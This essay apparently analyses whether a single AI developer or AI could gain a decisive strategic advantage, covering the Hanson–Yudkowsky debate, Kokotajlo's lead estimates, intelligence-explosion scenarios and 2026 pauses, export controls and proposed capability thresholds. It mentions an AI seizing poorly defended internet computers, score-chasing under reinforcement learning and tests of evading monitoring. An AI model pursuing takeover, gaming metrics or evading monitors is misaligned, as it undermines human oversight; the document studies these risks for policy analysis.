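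He also listed conditions that affect the leader's margin. It grows when earlier wins help with later ones, when a few design choices matter most, or when the first to arrive can easily seize a valuable resource. It shrinks when competitors need inputs from one another, share standards or can find out what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided outcomes. Hanson attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily.

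Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but put most weight on cumulative advantage and on a factor he added, recursivity, which is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought these factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A computer mouse helps an engineer work faster, but it can't design the next mouse. Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

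AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the feedback that Yudkowsky stressed is much stronger than anything Engelbart had. It might replace the large community that Hanson thought necessary. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level in research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But several companies have this feedback at the same time, so it doesn't by itself imply that one of them will get far ahead of the others.

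### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could dominate even if progress was gradual and spread among many. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo compared military power across time using Elo ratings from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of games. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. If so, a 30-year lead would sometimes have been enough to conquer the world. He reasoned that in a world moving 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to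 gain a decisive advantage.

In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets knows the most, even if its rivals together invent more. Keeping secrets is the hard part. England tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to leak less than a whole economy, noting that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its own atomic bomb.

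Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Similarly, when projects rely entirely on their own discoveries, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, however, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The lead in ideas still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks sharply.

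The table applies the lead formula to a six-month lead as the doubling time shortens from 3.6 months to 0.9 months.

| Cause of the speedup | Lead afterwards | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Secret discoveries, which the follower repeats six months later | 6 months | 102 |
| Public discoveries, which both use at once | 1.5 months | 3.2 |

Kokotajlo still thinks a shorter lead is enough when technology advances faster. He also suspects that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a period of fast progress would probably gain a decisive advantage. One reader asked whether domination depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. In that case, public discoveries would protect followers less than his correction suggests.

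Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but found this much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism, helped by better technology, rather than going to war with it.

### Who controls the feedback

Davidson and colleagues argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that the distribution of power depends on which parts of AI development drive the acceleration.

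| What drives the acceleration | Longest delay | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train new models | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make the chips | Also suppliers in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build factories | Also countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states |

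If progress requires only better software, one company could extend its lead using chips it already has, before anyone else can build a factory. Davidson and colleagues thought this would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI computing power was located in March 2025. If progress also requires more chips, the leader depends on miners, builders and power companies, which can demand a share of the gains. Hanson's point that competitors need one another's inputs would then apply much more strongly.

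### Leads in 2026

In 2026, developers and analysts described leads measured in months. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that Chinese models consistently trail American ones by months on benchmarks of general ability.

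A lead of several months is at the bottom of Kokotajlo's range for a decisive lead, which is 0.3 to 3 years. But that end of the range assumes the world is changing 100 times faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution. AI models may be improving that fast, but factories and armies are not, so such a lead is unlikely to be decisive yet.

Public models may not show the true gap between developers. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If two companies' public models are equally good, but one company releases its models immediately and the other waits four months, the second company is four months ahead.

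Kokotajlo predicted that leading companies would "go quiet" and hoard their innovations while living on money from investors, parent companies or governments. They have kept some models to themselves, but they keep selling new ones. One reason, given in Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), is that a company with large computing bills can't easily keep its best products off the market. Four of OpenAI's computing contracts total about $710 billion over several years, 14 times its reported annualized revenue.

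So far, the outcome looks more like what Hanson expected, with several projects close together, but trade in improvements explains little of it. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, including how much computing power they use for training. They seem to stay close mainly because they start from the same basic approach and then copy or rediscover one another's advances. Today's small gaps don't refute Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns a stronger feedback loop than anyone has shown to exist.

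### What rivals can buy and what they must discover

Rivals can close some gaps with money, but they can buy only part of what each of the four routes to more thinking requires.

| Gain | What a rival can buy | What it must discover or copy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster chips and fast services | Efficient ways to run a large model on many chips |
| Concurrency | More chips | Ways to organise agents so that they don't repeat work |
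| Bandwidth | Faster connections | Ways to choose what copies should share |
| Memory | More storage | Ways to use long contexts, and lessons from its own past work |

Better methods of thinking also come mostly from discovery. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. So a rival that bought as many chips would not necessarily get equally good models. In a software explosion, though, the developer with more chips would have an advantage.

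A rival can obtain a company's discoveries more easily than its data centres. An employee who changes jobs takes knowledge of how to build the next model. A thief who copies the weights gets the current model but not that knowledge, and still needs enough chips to run it. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take about 2.2 hours to send over a connection carrying a billion bits a second. Anthropic said it had postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better.

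Distillation is slower but doesn't require a break-in. A developer asks a better model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. A model that stays inside a company is much harder to distil, because outsiders can't easily get its answers. Developers can also learn from published research without copying a model at all.

Copying limits how many months ahead a developer can get, but each month of lead can matter much more when the field moves faster. If a company releases a model four months after finishing it, and rivals need another three months to copy it, the company is at most seven months ahead. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a seven-month lead is a ratio of about 3.8, but with a doubling time of 0.9 months, it is about 220. Rivals who copy fast enough to keep up today could fall far behind during an intelligence explosion, unless AI also made copying faster.

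### From better thinking to control

A developer with much better AI still has to turn its ideas into weapons, defences, wealth or political influence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how far physical work would hold back technology in general. Allowing for duplicated effort, making technology advance ten times faster would take about 21 times as much research, or about 80 times as much thinking if equipment and physical labour stayed fixed. The second figure assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing equipment. If the two were strict complements, no amount of thinking would be enough.

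The paper still considers a century of technological progress in a decade more likely than not. AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put enormous effort into designing the rest. Robots might later build factories and more robots, and industry could then keep doubling without waiting for human workers. But people would have to help build the first generation of robots, so this growth would probably start gradually.

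During that head start, the side with better factories might overtake the side with better AI. For example, a leader might design a new missile defence six months before its rival but need 18 months to build it. If the rival can build the same system in ten months, it finishes two months before the leader. If both need 18 months, the leader finishes first, but the rival has those 18 months to notice the construction and respond. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could tempt rivals to attack first, or threaten to.

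Some routes to power need far less construction. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one in cyberspace, and that people with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. If government work is automated, someone trying to seize power could also need fewer people to cooperate. These routes matter most for a company, because it has no army but may have the best AI.

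One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's review distinguishes a "broad" decisive advantage, across many abilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important ability. A tall advantage might be quicker to achieve, but the rest of the world could work on defences against that one ability. Another participant argues that anyone who controlled more than half the world's economic output could probably win by ordinary military force, so persuasion or hacking matters only if it would work with a smaller share.

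### Government limits on access

Governments can also affect who benefits from a lead. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order for voluntary government testing of advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) described the Commerce Department's measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5.

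OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the new arrangement involuntary licensing in practice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but calls this system arbitrary. Its writer suspects the government acted against Anthropic partly because of their earlier dispute over military uses of Claude.

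These measures restricted access to finished models, so they affected sales more directly than research. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. They could also widen the gap between a company's internal models and the ones its rivals can study or distil.

### Pauses and agreed limits

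A company that slows development loses part of its lead if others carry on. In September 2026 an OpenAI model connected to the internet during training because of a fault in the network filters. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and resumed training 11 days later. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause had a "real competitive cost".

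The table shows how much a rival would gain on a developer that stopped all progress for the length of each measure, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Measure | Length | Rival's relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 7% |
| Anthropic's new waiting period before it uses a leading model for capability research | 14 days | 9% |
| Anthropic's delay to its next large training run | At least 6 weeks | At least 30% |
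| Amodei's proposed legal wait before a new model helps build its successor | 60–90 days | 46–77% |

The real losses would be smaller, because other work continues during each of these measures. If every developer waits, the lead stays the same in months but gives a smaller advantage. For example, if a shared rule lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 to 5.4 months, the ratio for a six-month lead would fall from 3.2 to 2.2.

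On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to developers that broke the rules. Amodei instead wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block training or release.

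A threshold would not automatically reduce a lead. If every developer needed four months to prove its safeguards, a six-month lead would remain six months. The lead would shrink if followers prepared their safeguards before reaching the threshold, or if the leader shared its own.

Agreements also carry legal risks. In September, after the heads of several AI companies publicly supported slower development, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Infobae reports that the subscribers accused the companies of agreeing to a slowdown that would hold back their products.

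OpenAI proposed to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that better prediction of text underlies most of a model's abilities, and that perplexity would remain informative as ordinary tests became too easy.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It reflects only the first stage of training and misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of two OpenAI models:

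| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, or respond to it by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores in unintended ways. He prefers to combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside companies. He would also delay using a new model to build its successor.

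An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. A six-month lead would cover two 90-day waits, assuming each delayed progress by the full 90 days. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. They made policy as if a larger lead were always better. But a lead large enough to make American officials comfortable with slowing down might convince Chinese officials that they were about to lose for good.
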